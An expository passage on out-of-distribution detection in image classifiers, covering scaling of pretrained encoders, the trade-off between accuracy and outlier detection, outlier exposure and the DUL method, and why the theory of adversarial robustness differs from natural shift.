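*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three sizes of DINOv3 without labels or fine-tuning. Its detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average, relative to their usual spread in that direction. The average detection score over nine tasks rose from 98.4% for the smallest encoder to 99.0% and 99.4% for the larger ones. Nearly all of the gain came from one task, where the score rose from 86.4% to 97.0%. On another task it fell from 99.7% to 98.3%. Scores on the other seven were at or close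 to 100% for every size, so the tasks are too easy to show much about scaling.

The pretraining data for these encoders may also have included the supposed outliers. In the ImageNet experiments by Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer departed from the general trend, but its pretraining had included categories that served as unknown classes in the test. Li, Lu and colleagues likewise found strong detection when the pretraining data contained images similar to the outliers. Such pretraining is useful to an engineer who expects similar outliers, but it makes these scores weaker evidence that the encoders can detect animals or objects that no training set contains.

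### How both patterns can hold

Using a better network can improve every measure, but changing the loss in a fixed network improves one measure and worsens another. The following table is an invented example, in which each cell gives in-distribution accuracy and then the outlier detection score.

| Network | Label term only | Some weight on the input | More weight on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
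| Small network, little data | 90%, 80% | 89%, 83% | 87%, 85% |
| Large network, more data | 97%, 91% | 96%, 94% | 94%, 96% |

Within each row, accuracy falls as detection improves. If these are the best results available with that network and data, the row is a frontier, meaning that no other loss improves one measure without worsening the other. But every entry in the second row beats every entry in the first on both measures. The correlation between accuracy and detection is −0.95 within each row but +0.77 across all six models. More accurate classifiers therefore tend to detect outliers better when all six are compared, even though adjusting the loss of one network trades accuracy against detection.

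A badly trained network lies below its frontier. If the small network reached only 85% and 78% because training stopped too early, longer training could improve both measures without changing the loss function. Better training may also partly explain the improvements by Vaze and colleagues. Extra knowledge about the task can move the frontier itself without a larger network. Teney and colleagues report that methods using such knowledge on Camelyon exceed the highest accuracies in their own experiments, both in-distribution and under shift.

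Because of the frontier, a positive correlation across models also gives little guidance on how to set the mixing weight in a joint objective. Choosing the weight requires experiments that vary only that weight, such as those Chang Ortega and colleagues ran with JEM.

### When a detector rejects what it should recognise

A detector that responds to any departure from the training data will flag a coyote in snow as well as an elk. In an invented example, its scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for coyotes in familiar conditions, 2 for coyotes in snow and 3 for elk. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar coyotes flags 91% of the elk, but also 64% of the coyotes in snow. Raising the threshold to 3 flags only 16% of the coyotes in snow, but misses half the elk.

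Both figures can improve only if the score depends less on snow or more on species. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that requires detectors to accept shifted photographs of known classes, found this setting difficult for every method of the time. Training on altered images helped both in this setting and in ordinary outlier detection.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) removes most of the differences in style. Its 31,807 photographs come from 637 classes in the larger ImageNet collection that are not among the usual 1,000. In tests of nine detectors on 13 network designs, modern detectors were hardly better than the basic label-confidence score at finding these new classes. Much of their advantage on other benchmarks may therefore come from detecting changes in style.

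### Training on example outliers

A classifier can also learn from examples of outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a collection of unrelated images or texts to the training data and report much better detection, including of outliers unlike those in the collection. For a classifier with K classes, the objective that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes amounts to

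$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Bigl[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid\tilde x)\Bigr]$$

where x is a normal input and x̃ an example outlier. The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes that minimum is 2.30, while giving 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others costs 4.15. Unlike a reconstruction or likelihood term, it doesn't require the network to model the input.

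The comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows how outlier exposure affects accuracy. They made their shifted images by adding Gaussian noise to the ordinary test images. DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning) is their own method.

| Known classes | Training | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Outlier detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 96.1% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
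| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels only | 81.0% | 56.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 80.2% | 45.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.3% | 56.3% | 95.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Labels only | 85.2% | 74.8% | 87.0% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 84.9% | 74.8% | 89.1% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | DUL | 85.7% | 75.6% | 89.3% |

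Outlier exposure hardly changed in-distribution accuracy on any dataset. On CIFAR-10 it raised the detection score by more than nine points but lowered accuracy on noisy images by almost 15 points. On the ImageNet classes it did no harm but helped little. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also found that outlier exposure was the best method on standard benchmarks but did not work well at larger scale.

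The drop in accuracy also depends on the choice of example outliers. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table come from training with small versions of ImageNet photographs. With a different collection, accuracy on noisy images fell by about seven points instead of 15. Miller and colleagues point out that ImageNet includes all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Unless Zhang and colleagues removed those classes, the network was trained to be uncertain about some images of cats and trucks.

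Zhang and colleagues also varied λ for a related method that trains the network to give outliers a higher energy than normal images.

| λ | Error on noisy images | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.001 | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 24.4% | 6.1% |

The first step reduced the share of missed outliers by almost six points at no cost, so the original classifier was not on the frontier. Increasing λ further exchanged one kind of error for the other, and the last step added eight points of classification error for a gain of only two in detection. (The error without outlier training is lower here than in the main comparison, where it is 12.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

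### The theorem behind the conflict

Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the cross-entropy for shifted inputs:

$$\text{loss under shift}\;\ge\;C-\sqrt2\,\mathbb E\bigl[\mathcal L_{\text{out}}-\log K\bigr]^{1/2}-2d$$

L_out is the uncertainty term from outlier exposure, computed on the test outliers. C is a constant that depends on the data and the kind of network. The distance d measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers of that kind can change from shifted inputs to outliers. As the network approaches equal probabilities on outliers, L_out falls to log K, the square-root term vanishes and the limit rises. If outliers and shifted inputs are easy to tell apart, d can be large enough to make the limit negative, and the theorem then imposes no constraint.

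The theorem also concerns the loss, not accuracy. With ten classes, a network that assigns 11% probability to the right class and slightly less than 10% to each of the others has a high loss of 2.2 but still picks the right label. The measured drop in accuracy therefore doesn't follow from the theorem and is separate evidence.

DUL avoids making the label probabilities more uncertain. Its network outputs a positive number for each class, and the label probabilities are these numbers divided by their total. Outputs of 90 and 10 give "coyote" a probability of 90%, and so do outputs of 9 and 1, but the smaller total indicates weaker evidence. DUL trains the network to produce smaller totals for example outliers while keeping its label probabilities close to what they were before. A detector can then use the total to identify outliers without changing the label.

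In the table, DUL keeps or slightly improves accuracy on noisy images and detects outliers about as well as outlier exposure. This suggests that the loss of accuracy came mainly from using label confidence for two purposes. But the accuracy figures don't show how many noisy images the detector would reject, so they test only part of the conflict. DUL also needs example outliers, and a system that uses only DUL's label confidence would still classify an elk as a coyote with high confidence.

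### Why adversarial robustness is a different case

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known proof of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Its classification problem has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

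With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is therefore right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who knows the label and can change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

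The theorem states that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under such an attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 95%, a classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack. To exceed 95% accuracy, it has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The attack makes ordinary examples look just like the ones where the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier gets them wrong. More data or a larger network can't remove this conflict, because it follows from the distribution.

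Natural shift doesn't usually move thousands of features against the correct label. If each weak feature moved by 0.06 in a random direction, their average would typically change by only 0.0006, and accuracy would stay at about 99.9%. In Miller and colleagues' model, too, the relation between the two accuracies can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift. A natural shift, such as a change of hospital or habitat, might also reverse many weak features at once, and accuracy would fall in the same way. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular natural shift does this.

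The theorem applies even less to outliers, because it assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes and that the classifier must label it. A detector could flag an elk without changing how the classifier labels bobcats and coyotes.
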